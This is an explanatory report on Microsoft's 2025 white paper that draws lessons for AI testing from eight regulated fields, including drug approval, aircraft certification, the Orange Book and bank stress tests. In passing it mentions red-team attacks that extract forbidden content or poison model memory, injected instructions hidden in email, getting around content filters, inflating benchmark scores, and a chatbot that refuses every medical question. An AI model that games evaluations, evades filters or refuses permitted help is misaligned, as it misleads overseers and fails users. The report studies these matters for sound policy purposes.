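# Natasha Crampton's office at Microsoft and its 2025 report on what other fields can teach AI testing

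## How the report came about and who wrote it

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, heads the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules for AI and contributes to public policy on it. On 11 August 2025 the office published a white paper on what older fields can teach people who test AI. It draws on eight case studies in which outside experts describe testing in pharmaceuticals, medical devices, aviation, nuclear energy, cybersecurity, banking, genome editing and nanoscience. The project had begun almost two years earlier as an inquiry into which international institution, if any, could serve as a model for governing AI.

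### Crampton and her office

Crampton comes from Auckland and leads the office from Seattle, according to RNZ's *Calling Home*. She was previously lead counsel to the Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft on responsible AI. She also took a seat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in a personal capacity, according to UN Global Compact's speaker biography, *Natasha Crampton*. She is the first person to hold her title and has held it since 2019, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton*. She still held it on 1 September 2026, the date of her latest signed article on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog.

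Microsoft first wrote its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and rebuilt them in the year to mid-2026. Crampton explained in Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that the Standard combines core requirements that always apply with extra ones for particular situations, such as AI with strong hacking skills.

The office also helps decide how products reach the market. Product teams must submit a planned use of AI for review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The reviewers have handled over 1,900 such cases since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The people behind the white paper therefore know testing firsthand, but they also advise governments while working for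 a company that sells AI and would have to follow whatever testing rules those governments adopt.

### What AI evaluation means

An AI evaluation is a structured assessment of what an AI model or system can do, how well it performs and how it can fail. Microsoft's staff acknowledge in the FAQ on the project's website, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, that there is no agreed way to sort evaluations into types. They take their definition from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on advanced AI. That definition covers benchmarking, red teaming and audits, whether done before or after release.

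A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Often a second AI model does the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government testing bodies. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says automatic grading can handle large numbers of results and treats different models alike. But Microsoft acknowledges that its own researchers have found serious gaps in the validity of evaluations that use one AI to judge another.

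In red teaming, testers act as attackers, for example by trying to get forbidden content out of a model or to plant false information in its memory. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 such operations in 2025. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but does not by itself show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

A model is the trained AI itself, while a system is the product around it, with its instructions, tools, filters and users. For example, Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2 is a model, and Bing Image Creator is a product that contains it. Testing the model alone can overstate the danger, because a filter in the product may catch what the model gets wrong. It can also understate the danger, because a model that only writes text can do limited damage on its own, but if a product gives it access to someone's email, a malicious instruction hidden in a message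 becomes a real threat.

The other distinction is between pre-deployment testing, which happens before a product goes on sale or into use, and post-deployment monitoring, which means watching for failures and harms afterwards. Regulators of medicines and medical devices call these pre-market testing and post-market monitoring.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is harder to test than ordinary software. A payroll program has a specification, so the tester can enter known hours and wages and check the total. A chatbot accepts anything a person can type, and most questions have many acceptable answers, so the tester must choose a small sample of inputs to stand for all the others and decide what counts as a good reply. Microsoft adds that the same product serves many purposes, with effects on people that range from trivial to serious. Older machine learning models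 were easier to test because each usually had one defined use. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools and memory, are harder still, because the risk depends on how someone has connected the parts and what permissions they have.

Current evaluations often fail to predict how AI will perform in real use, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, prepared by more than a hundred experts. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives two of the reasons: models can produce inflated test scores, and test conditions can differ materially from those in the real world.

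### From global institutions to testing

The project grew out of a trend of proposing AI institutions based on existing ones. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Others preferred the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

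To find out how far such comparisons could go, Microsoft brought people who had studied or worked in these institutions to its Redmond campus for a day-long workshop in October 2023. Besides the three bodies above, they discussed the physics laboratory CERN and two bodies that deal with global finance, the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force. Microsoft then invited each expert to write a chapter. Sir Chris Llewellyn Smith, a former director general of CERN, wrote about CERN, and the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz wrote about civil aviation. In May 2024 Microsoft published the chapters, along with its own proposals, in an e-book called *Global Governance*. Crampton and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed the foreword.

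Smith and Crampton reported there that the workshop had changed their question. Asking which institution was the best match for AI had turned out to be less useful than asking which jobs such institutions do and whether AI needs the same jobs done. They settled on four:

- monitoring and managing risks of global importance
- setting common standards
- building scientific agreement
- widening access to resources

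Each of the institutions did at least one of these, so all of them were relevant, but none was a template, partly for historical reasons. The civil aviation body took shape as the Second World War was ending, when governments were more willing to sign formal treaties than they are now.

The Carnegie Endowment shared Microsoft's view, observing in March 2024 that the search for a single institutional solution had already faded because the problems and the parties involved were too varied.

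After publication, the team presented the book at roundtables in several parts of the world. Amanda Craig Deckard, senior director of public policy in the Office of Responsible AI, said in the first episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that participants kept asking why Microsoft had left out other fields, such as pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity. She said the team was also looking for a narrower problem than global governance, one that arises at every level from the single company to the international agreement. It chose testing, which policymakers were already discussing as a basis for trust in AI.

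Craig Deckard gave slightly different accounts of how the fields were chosen. In the first episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she said that genome editing had come from the team's own reading, and that the team had added nanoscience after looking for other general-purpose technologies, which have many unrelated uses and whose risks depend heavily on the use. In the last episode, she said that all the new fields had come from feedback on the first study. Five of the final eight fields were new. Aviation, nuclear energy and finance carried over from the first study, but with a change of subject. For finance, the second study covered bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe economic shock.

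### The workshop of December 2024

The office gathered its second group of experts in December 2024 and first asked them how their fields define risk and whether they had managed to set risk thresholds, the levels beyond which a risk is unacceptable. AI companies and governments were arguing about this at the time. Experts from fields built around one kind of product or activity, such as civil aviation and nuclear energy, gave clear answers fairly quickly. Craig Deckard recalled that those from genome editing and nanoscience could not, because in their fields the answer depends on what the technology is used for.

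The next day Microsoft's public policy team met to decide which field to follow. They had expected the workshop to identify an approach that would solve part of the problem, at least for a while, but nobody could name one. Craig Deckard summed up the reaction as "None of them are applying perfectly," though she thought every field had something useful to offer.

She explained that fields can resemble AI in some respects and differ from it in others. Genome editing and nanoscience come closest to AI in breadth of use. Fields also differ in whether they test physical objects. Aircraft are physical, while AI is mostly intangible, and Craig Deckard thought it resembled cybersecurity in this respect and, to some extent, financial services. She also put genome editing in this group, which is odd because the technique alters living cells. Fields have also made different choices about how detailed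 their rules should be, how much to test before release and monitor afterwards, and what to leave to companies, governments or independent experts.

The conclusion that no single field fits is believable, and the office had reached much the same one about institutions a year earlier. But Microsoft's policy staff drew this conclusion without a vote by the experts, and the only account of the discussion is the one Craig Deckard gave on the company's podcast six months later. The conclusion also leaves Microsoft with a lot of freedom. If no field is the right model, somebody has to decide which features to copy from each, and a company may prefer to leave some out, most obviously strict testing before sale.

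### Publication and authorship

Microsoft released the case studies on 23 June 2025. Craig Deckard and Chad Atalla, an applied scientist at Microsoft Research, introduced them in a blog post, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025). The white paper later took the same title.

| Field | Case study | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | *The History and Evolution of Testing in Pharmaceutical Regulation* | Daniel Benamouzig, Daniel Carpenter |
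| Medical devices | *Medical Device Testing* | Mateo Aboy, Timo Minssen |
| Civil aviation | *Testing in Aircraft Design and Manufacturing* | Paul Alp |
| Nuclear energy | *Testing in the Nuclear Industry* | Pablo Cantero, Gerónimo Poletto Antonacci |
| Cybersecurity | *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing* | Stewart Baker |
| Banking | *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests* | Kathryn Judge |
| Genome editing | *Governance of Genome Editing in Human Therapeutics and Agricultural Applications* | Alta Charo, Andy Greenfield |
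| Nanoscience | *The regulatory landscape of nanoscience and nanotechnology* | Jennifer Dionne |

The podcast, hosted by Kathleen Sullivan of Microsoft Research, started the same day and ran weekly until 21 July. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) lists episodes on only some of the fields, with none devoted to aviation, nuclear energy, banking or nanoscience. Charo, a bioethicist and legal scholar, spoke about genome editing. Carpenter, who studies pharmaceutical regulation at Harvard, shared an episode with Minssen, a law professor in Copenhagen. The cybersecurity guest was Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who had contributed to the research but had not written the case study. In each of these three episodes, a Microsoft employee also drew parallels with AI. Craig Deckard was the guest in the first and last episodes, which made her the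 project's main public voice.

The white paper, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), followed on 11 August and has three parts. In Part 1 the office brings together the eight cases and draws lessons for AI. Part 2 is a survey of joint efforts to improve AI evaluation, and Part 3 contains recommendations for policymakers. Microsoft's page for the paper lists the Office of Responsible AI as the only author. Crampton runs that office and put her name to the 2024 e-book, but Microsoft does not credit her as an author of the 2025 paper, so it would be wrong to quote it as hers.

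Twelve outside authors are therefore responsible for the accounts of their own fields, and the office is responsible for the lessons and recommendations. Microsoft describes the authors as independent, but it organised the study, published their work and decided which of their points to carry over to AI. The case studies are also available separately, so readers can check a lesson in the white paper against the case behind it.

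## Fields that require testing before use: medicines, medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants

In four of the eight fields, a company generally may not sell or operate a product until an outside authority has accepted evidence about its safety. When Microsoft introduced the case studies, it judged that such regimes give strong assurance but can take a lot of resources and adapt slowly. The case studies show that they can take a lot of resources, but the evidence that they adapt slowly is more mixed, because regulators in each field have found ways to be flexible. The assurance also depends on conditions that AI often does not meet.

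### Medicines

In their case study for Microsoft, Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter describe the control of medicines as approval regulation, which combines required experiments with a state veto. The company must carry out a minimum set of experiments, and the authority uses some of the results to decide whether the product may go further. Without required tests, the authority would have little evidence for its decision, and the company could release the product whatever the tests showed if the authority had no veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give an example of testing rules without a veto. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers report certain test results on powerful AI models but did not require approval before release.

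The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the best-known approval regulator, gained much of its power in response to disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, later caused birth defects in thousands of infants around the world, according to The Conversation's *Drugs*. Congress responded in 1962 by also requiring proof that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

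Take a new pill for arthritis. The company first tries it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the animal data, the design of the planned study and the lead investigator's qualifications, and an ethics board must approve the study, as AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment* explains. The human trials then start small and grow as the evidence accumulates, according to University of Akron's *The Tradeoffs Involved in New Drug Approval* (2020):

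- **Phase 1:** healthy volunteers take the pill, mainly to show whether it is toxic.
- **Phase 2:** people with arthritis take it, and researchers often compare them with patients who do not. They look further at safety and begin to look for a benefit.
- **Phase 3:** a large randomized trial measures the benefit properly. Chance decides who gets the pill, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the pill and not from the kind of person who chose to take it.

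The trials also have to establish the dose. Carpenter explained on Microsoft's podcast that researchers work out a dose-response curve, which shows how much benefit each dose provides and when a larger dose stops adding much. If 20 milligrams of the arthritis pill relieved pain as well as 40 and caused fewer stomach bleeds, the company would have good reason to seek approval for 20. The FDA then approves the pill for a particular disease, dose, frequency and method of taking it.

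Companies run the trials themselves, and Carpenter called it a common myth that the FDA does. The agency sets many of the requirements, sees the results at about the same time as the company and finally receives a massive dossier of trial and manufacturing data. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76 percent of the priority ones and 68 percent of the standard ones in the first round of review.

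Most drugs that fail do so before the FDA decides whether to approve them. About 63 percent of drug programs move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 30 percent from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 58 percent from Phase 3 to approval, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). At these rates, about one in nine drugs that enter Phase 1 is approved. The FDA's veto therefore has much of its effect without being used, because companies drop drugs that they no longer expect to get approved or to make money on.

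This testing is expensive. Research spending per approved drug ranges from under $1 billion to over $2 billion, with failed candidates accounting for a third, according to the blog post *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. That is a rough estimate, and a careful company would do some of the testing anyway. Carpenter worries that some useful drugs arrive late or never because the expected profit does not justify the trials. The cost also affects which companies' products the regulator misjudges. In the mathematical model in Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, wrongly approved products come more often from large firms and wrongly rejected ones from small firms when testing is short. The pattern reverses when testing is long.

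The money pays for evidence that patients and doctors could not gather for themselves. Someone who takes the arthritis pill and feels better cannot tell whether the pill caused the improvement. Carpenter thinks that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomized trials and less reason to trust medicines. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they cannot enter the market without approval, while large technology firms can often treat fines as a cost of business.

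### Studies that companies owe after approval

The FDA has tried to speed up the process, especially for serious diseases with few treatments. One way is to accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the result that matters. For a cancer drug, the FDA might accept evidence that tumors shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Surrogate endpoints can be misleading, so Carpenter wants companies to follow up after approval.

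Companies often run late on the studies they must do after approval. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* defines a postmarketing requirement as a study that a law or regulation requires a company to carry out after approval. The agency set 316 of them in fiscal 2018. By its fiscal 2024 report, companies had completed 112 (35 percent), and another 75 (24 percent) were delayed, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. Of all open requirements, 70 percent were on schedule. Companies may still finish the delayed studies, so the figures do not show how many they will never do.

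Some drug trials planned for after approval never happen, experts told Microsoft. Craig Deckard gave two reasons on Microsoft's podcast: the incentives favor testing before sale, and regulators have limited resources to enforce testing afterwards. A company earns nothing from a drug until it finishes the trials needed for approval. After approval, the drug is already bringing in money, and another trial costs more and may show that the drug does not work. Deckard contrasted this with software security, where weaker testing before sale may have encouraged more searching for flaws afterwards.

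Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) modeled a regulator that lets companies sell products on preliminary evidence but doesn't know what further tests will cost them. They estimated that designing this conditional approval better could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to society.

AI evaluators already rely on something like surrogate endpoints, usually without follow-up studies. Chad Atalla of Microsoft Research said on Microsoft's podcast that evaluators tend to measure a behavior and assume it predicts some later harm, because few people study the harm itself. Atalla saw no AI equivalent of a Phase 3 trial. Atalla thought such trials would take too long to complete before each release, but that someone should fund or require them in the background.

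Atalla also liked that drug regulators weigh safety and benefit together, whereas AI evaluators often measure them separately. A chatbot that refused every medical question would do well on a test of harmful advice but be useless to a worried parent.

But the arthritis pill remains the same molecule as long as it is on sale, and the FDA approves it for named diseases. A company may update its chatbot every few weeks, and people may use it for homework one day and legal advice the next. A long trial of one version in one use would give a regulator much less information about what it had approved.

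### Medical devices

Medical devices vary far more than medicines. Timo Minssen said on Microsoft's podcast that they range from tongue depressors to pacemakers and diagnostic software, with about two million kinds by a World Health Organization estimate. Regulators therefore sort them by risk and intended use, and usually require more evidence for riskier devices.

Mateo Aboy and Minssen, in their case study for Microsoft, name three sources of evidence about a medical device before it is sold. Bench tests take place in a laboratory without patients. For example, a machine might bend a pacemaker's wire repeatedly until it breaks. Performance standards set measurable requirements, such as how far a thermometer's reading may be off. Clinical studies test the device on people. A tongue depressor needs little of this evidence, while a high-risk implant may need years of clinical trials that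 cost millions of dollars.

Manufacturers, independent laboratories and regulators all do some of the testing. In the United States, the FDA decides whether a high-risk medical device may go on sale. In the European Union, private certification bodies designated by governments assess most of the riskier devices.

The American system for approving medical devices dates from 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had caused serious infections. Under the same law, a maker can often avoid clinical trials by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. More than nine in ten of the AI-enabled devices on sale in the United States reached the market this way. Most of them have therefore faced much lighter testing than a new drug, so their number is weak evidence that strict approval can keep up with AI.

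Europe provides the clearest support for Microsoft's complaint about slowness. The rules European countries introduced from 1990 required too little clinical evidence. Officials began revising them in 2008, new laws followed in 2017, and governments postponed full implementation until at least 2027. Minssen also thinks that long, expensive approval is a barrier for small companies and that regulators sometimes scrutinize low-risk products too much. But he thinks high testing standards are right for devices that keep people alive or stay inside the body, provided that the authorities have the money and staff to enforce them.

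Device regulation also offers the best reply to the objection that AI changes too often for approval. In the United States, regulators can approve a maker's planned changes to AI software in advance. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumors on scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and set the accuracy that each new version must reach. The regulator would then judge both the product and the plan for changing it.

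This only helps with changes the maker can describe beforehand. It suits the tumor program because the purpose stays the same and experts can check the answers. The maker of a general chatbot would struggle to list the next version's new abilities, let alone the uses customers will find for them.

Minssen wants ways to detect unplanned changes in a device's behavior, and quick communication between maker and regulator when they occur. He added that evidence from this monitoring could justify moving a device to a lower risk class if it became more accurate. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that some AI devices behave unpredictably in ways that appear only in use. The think tank proposes periodically retesting devices whose unpredictable behavior could seriously hurt patients.

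### Aircraft

Paul Alp's case study for Microsoft lists four purposes of testing in aviation: to develop a design, to verify that it works and is robust, to show an authority that it complies with the regulations, and to check that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. A manufacturer might bend a trial wing while choosing its shape, load the final version to its limits, give the results to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and then inspect the wings that leave the factory. The final check matters less for AI because copies of a model are identical, although customers may connect them to very different tools.

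Some features need no test. The maker can instead show compliance by:

- analysis, such as calculating the load on a part
- an earlier finding that the same feature complied
- inspection
- system architecture, for example a backup that takes over when the main part fails

The maker supplies the aircraft and the pilot for the official flight tests. Before they begin, it must show that the structure complies, finish the ground tests, prove that the aircraft matches the design and hand over its own flight-test report, according to *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), a course from ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair businesses. The FAA may also fly tests to check the maker's report on how it corrected its measurements (ARSA, 2025).

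If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate, which covers the design and its operating limits. Changes to the design may need an amended or supplemental certificate. In *AC 21-60*, a draft guidance document, the FAA offers to consider other ways for makers to show compliance.

Relying on earlier findings saves work, but it can leave serious dangers undetected. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, with added software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020. This is probably aviation's closest parallel to the problem with AI updates, because a software change made a familiar product dangerous and the approval process missed it. It also qualifies the claim that certification provides strong assurance, since the 737 MAX had been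 certified.

### Nuclear plants

*Testing in the Nuclear Industry*, written for Microsoft by Pablo Cantero, Gerónimo Poletto Antonacci and three colleagues, distinguishes two styles of regulation. Prescriptive rules specify how to do something, such as which material to use for a pipe. Performance-based rules set a limit on risk and let the designer choose how to stay below it. Under either style, the operator uses tests to show that the plant meets particular requirements. Operators also test to keep the plant producing electricity or medical isotopes.

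In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that the risk of a reactor accident promptly killing someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in other kinds of accidents. Engineers can't test this directly by running thousands of reactors until one fails, so they estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply breaks down, partly from tests, and combine the figures into a risk for the whole plant. This helps explain why the nuclear experts at Microsoft's workshop could answer questions about thresholds so readily. A language model has no list of parts with known failure rates, so a regulator would have trouble checking whether it met a similar limit.

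The tests also come in stages, so that mistakes show up while they can do little damage. Argentina's atomic energy commission tested the main cooling system of the RA-10 research reactor with dummy fuel. Tests with a chain reaction in the core were still to come, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Argentina balances nuclear priorities*. AI companies can copy staged testing more easily than the numerical limit, by giving a new model to a few outside testers before releasing it to the public.

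Accidents have repeatedly changed nuclear rules, especially the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test, so a badly run test can itself be dangerous.

The time that testing takes is harder to measure. Unit 3 of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took fourteen years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch AI tools to speed up nuclear power plant*, but that figure covers the whole project, not just testing. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* describes a sandbox that regulators in the United Kingdom have developed to work out with companies how to check innovations that have little track record. The nuclear regulator has used this approach to consider AI in nuclear installations.

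### Whether approval could work for AI

Carpenter doubts that regulators could simply apply the FDA's method to the most advanced AI. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the method works partly because the regulator can identify the product, a molecule. With AI, the regulator would first have to decide whether to approve the model, each update or each system that another company builds on it. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong with a medicine, such as liver damage, and have standard ways to measure it. People still disagree about which harms advanced AI could cause, and for many of them nobody can give a credible probability.

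Drug companies would also find it hard to test or sell a new medicine in secret, because they need hospitals, outside scientists and insurers, but an AI company can develop and use a model inside its own offices. Harm from AI may also spread to people who never used the product, which is less common with medicines.

These differences matter most for the strong assurance that Microsoft credits to strict regimes. That assurance comes from tests that predict what happens in use, and current AI evaluations often fail to predict this. A government could easily copy the veto, but without such tests it might impose much of the cost and delay for less of the benefit. The objection is weaker for AI with one defined job, such as the tumor program.

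Other writers are more open to approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of it for frontier AI (the most advanced models), but recommends a good deal of preparation before regulators apply it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule it out either, and think governments could learn from experiments with other rules and from better evaluations. They also list Microsoft among those that had proposed FDA-style licensing for AI by 2023, which makes the company's later emphasis on the drawbacks of strict regimes more striking.

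## Fields that test continually or use by use: cybersecurity, banking, gene editing and nanotechnology

In the other four fields, testing rarely ends when an authority accepts a product. Attackers keep looking for new ways into software, and a bank's loans and investments change every day. Genome editing and nanotechnology are techniques with many uses, so regulators mostly test what people make with them. Microsoft calls cybersecurity and bank stress testing more adaptive fields, where tests may inform decisions about risk more than they trigger enforcement. That description fits software security fairly well, but US banks have had to raise billions of dollars because of their test results.

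### Certifying secure computers

Computer security became a problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one machine at once. In his case study for Microsoft, Stewart Baker explains that defense and intelligence agencies feared ordinary users would access classified data. Many experts wanted to set security standards and test computers against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

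The best-known attempt was the Orange Book, a set of criteria that the US Department of Defense published in 1983. Steven Lipner reviewed it before publication and later led Microsoft's program for writing more secure software. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes a ladder of classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a mathematically verified design. Two classes in the middle mattered most in practice:

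- **C2:** users could decide who else might open their files, and the system kept records of what people did.
- **B1:** files also carried labels such as "Secret", which the system enforced whatever the user wanted. A program that had opened a Secret file could not copy its contents into a file that people without clearance could read.

The government expected manufacturers to start at C2 and climb, because it assumed that customers would want the stronger protection.

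The criteria were hard to apply. An early draft named IBM's security product RACF as a likely C2, but in 1984 it reached only C1. People at the time blamed a missing safeguard. A new file could contain remnants of a deleted one, and IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the system too much. Evaluators and manufacturers also argued over wording, such as whether the "named objects" that the Orange Book required systems to control included the channels through which running programs exchange messages. The people who wrote the criteria had worked in the same small community for years and knew what the wording meant, but others carried out the evaluations. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

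Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents, even for the lower classes, because they could not understand the products without them. According to Lipner, manufacturers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to the programmers.

Few customers wanted the stronger systems, and by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. A navy laboratory had tried the strict labeling rules on military email and found the result almost unusable. The government settled for requiring the lower C2 rating at agencies that handled national security information, and more products then went through evaluation. According to Schneier on Security's *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001), commercial buyers had little reason to care because certification was expensive, only a few laboratories could do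 it, and the classes did not suit civilian needs.

Other countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, so a manufacturer might have to go through evaluation twice. In 1999 governments agreed on the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced both the Orange Book and its European rival. This ended the duplication, but not the more serious problem that certified products stood up to attack no better than others, which became clear after independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it kept only narrow tests of particular features.

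Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good. Most large manufacturers did add the C2 features, which are common today, but they might have done so without the Orange Book. Lipner spent years on the manufacturers' side of these arguments, but the scheme's retreat in 2014 supports his conclusion. The evaluators had mostly checked whether a product had the right features and documents, not whether an attacker could get in. AI certification could easily repeat this mistake, for example by confirming that a chatbot has a content filter without testing how easily a determined user could get around it.

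Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said on Microsoft's podcast that good evidence of what works in cybersecurity is still very hard to find. When a security chief proposes a new defense, the company's board asks how much harm it will prevent and whether it is worth the money, and often nobody can say. Martin suggested using standards and testing to get 80 or 90 percent of the way and then applying judgment, because a company can meet every standard and still neglect what matters most to its defense.

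Martin also warned that very high entry standards can keep out new companies. Around fifteen years earlier, British guidance had in effect told small businesses to defend themselves against hostile states, which they could never have afforded. But even in cybersecurity, large companies sometimes prefer binding rules to flexible guidance. In about 2018, British telecoms companies asked the government to put its security requests into law, as long as it drew up the rules with them. Managers could then tell their boards that the expense was compulsory and that competitors had to pay it too.

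### Looking for flaws after release

Much of software security now depends on people who look for flaws in products already in use. A researcher might discover, for example, that changing one number in a web address opens a stranger's medical records. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that can fix it and usually withholds the details until a repair is ready. Some companies pay for such reports, a practice known as a bug bounty.

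Craig Deckard had these practices in mind when she contrasted software with medicines on Microsoft's podcast. She thinks fields concentrate their effort on the stage they emphasize, before sale for medicines and after sale for software, and that the other stage suffers.

This is plausible, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Anyone with a computer and the right skills can look for flaws in a program, and the company can send out a repair overnight. Finding a rare side effect of a pill may take thousands of patients, and the company cannot fix pills that patients have already taken. The history of the Orange Book also counts against a neat trade-off between testing before and after release. Some software went through long evaluations before sale and outsiders still found flaws in it, so more testing before release would not have made the later search unnecessary.

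The approach leaves users exposed until someone finds the flaw and the company fixes it. A report also achieves nothing if nobody has time to act on it. This matters more as AI makes flaws easier to search for, since the people who maintain the software still have to check each report and write the fix.

Tori Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red-teaming operations, said on Microsoft's podcast that many flaws in AI systems are traditional security vulnerabilities. Disclosure should work well for those. If an AI assistant can open files that its user has no right to see, for example, an engineer can correct the permissions. But a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice is harder to repair, because there may be no faulty line of code to change, and retraining it could alter its behavior elsewhere.

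### Bank stress tests

Kathryn Judge's case study for Microsoft describes how a bank stress test usually works. The regulator sets a scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment and a collapse in asset prices. The bank supplies data on its loans and investments, and the regulator uses a model to estimate how much the bank would lose. The regulator then checks how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. If too little would be left, the regulator usually makes the bank build up capital by paying out less to shareholders.

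The first such tests in the United States took place in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Investors did not know which banks were sound and assumed the worst. A harsh test could show which ones were, but it could also start a panic if it exposed a weak bank that nobody could rescue. Judge explains that regulators are reluctant to run a revealing public test unless they can contain the consequences. They could in 2009, because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed to raise enough money from investors. The regulators could therefore be strict, and investors had reason to believe the results.

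Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, described the outcome in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Ten of the 19 institutions had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of them raised what they needed privately within six months. Bank shares recovered after the results came out, though the government's other rescue measures also helped.

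The Federal Reserve made the tests a regular exercise, and from 2011 it could object to a bank's plans and restrict its payments to shareholders. In 2020 it began to turn each large bank's result into a capital requirement, which it calls the stress capital buffer. Barr gave the formula in September 2025:

**Buffer = projected fall in the capital ratio + one year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent**

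A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A hypothetical bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, weighted this way, has a ratio of 12 percent. In the scenario, the Federal Reserve's models project that the bank would lose $3 billion, which would lower the ratio by 3 percentage points to 9 percent if the assets stayed the same. The bank also plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends, which adds another 0.5 points, so its buffer is 3.5 percent, or $3.5 billion, on top of the basic minimum that applies to all banks.

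If the models had projected a loss of $4 billion, the buffer would have been $4.5 billion. With a loss of $1 billion, the sum would have been 1.5 percent, below the 2.5 percent minimum, so the bank would have needed a $2.5 billion buffer.

In this system the test result is the main input to a legal requirement. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's suggestion that such tests mainly inform, as is Judge's own description, in which a poor result usually forces the bank to build up capital. The Federal Reserve has also run some scenarios for information only, such as the failure of large financial firms that are not banks, but these supplement a binding test.

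A better argument for Microsoft's position is that binding consequences can spoil a test. In December 2024, banking associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of parts of its testing process, seeking a chance to comment on the models and scenarios before it used them. The Federal Reserve then proposed to publish both for comment and to average the results over two years. Barr voted against the proposals, comparing full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. He also thought banks would object only to the parts of the models that raised their requirements, so the test would weaken over time.

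He had evidence that banks adapt to the test. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term protection against a deep recession. The protection cut their projected losses by billions of dollars but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. AI developers who know what a benchmark contains face a similar temptation, since they can raise the score without making the model better at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

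To solve this, Barr proposed to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and to raise those requirements through other rules to compensate. He acknowledged that the general rules would fit each bank's particular risks less closely. His proposal supports separating learning about risk from enforcing limits, but it keeps the limits, so a government that copied only the informative test would leave out half of the proposal. Large banks' capital ratios have risen from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more since the crisis, and Barr thinks the stress test contributed directly.

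### Why genome editing and nanoscience have no general risk threshold

Genome editing removes, adds or alters pieces of the DNA of a plant, animal or person. Alta Charo distinguished on Microsoft's podcast between a hazard, which is something that can go wrong, and a risk, which also depends on how likely the hazard is to cause harm. One hazard of genome editing is that it may change a gene the scientist didn't intend to change. How much that matters depends on what the scientist is editing.

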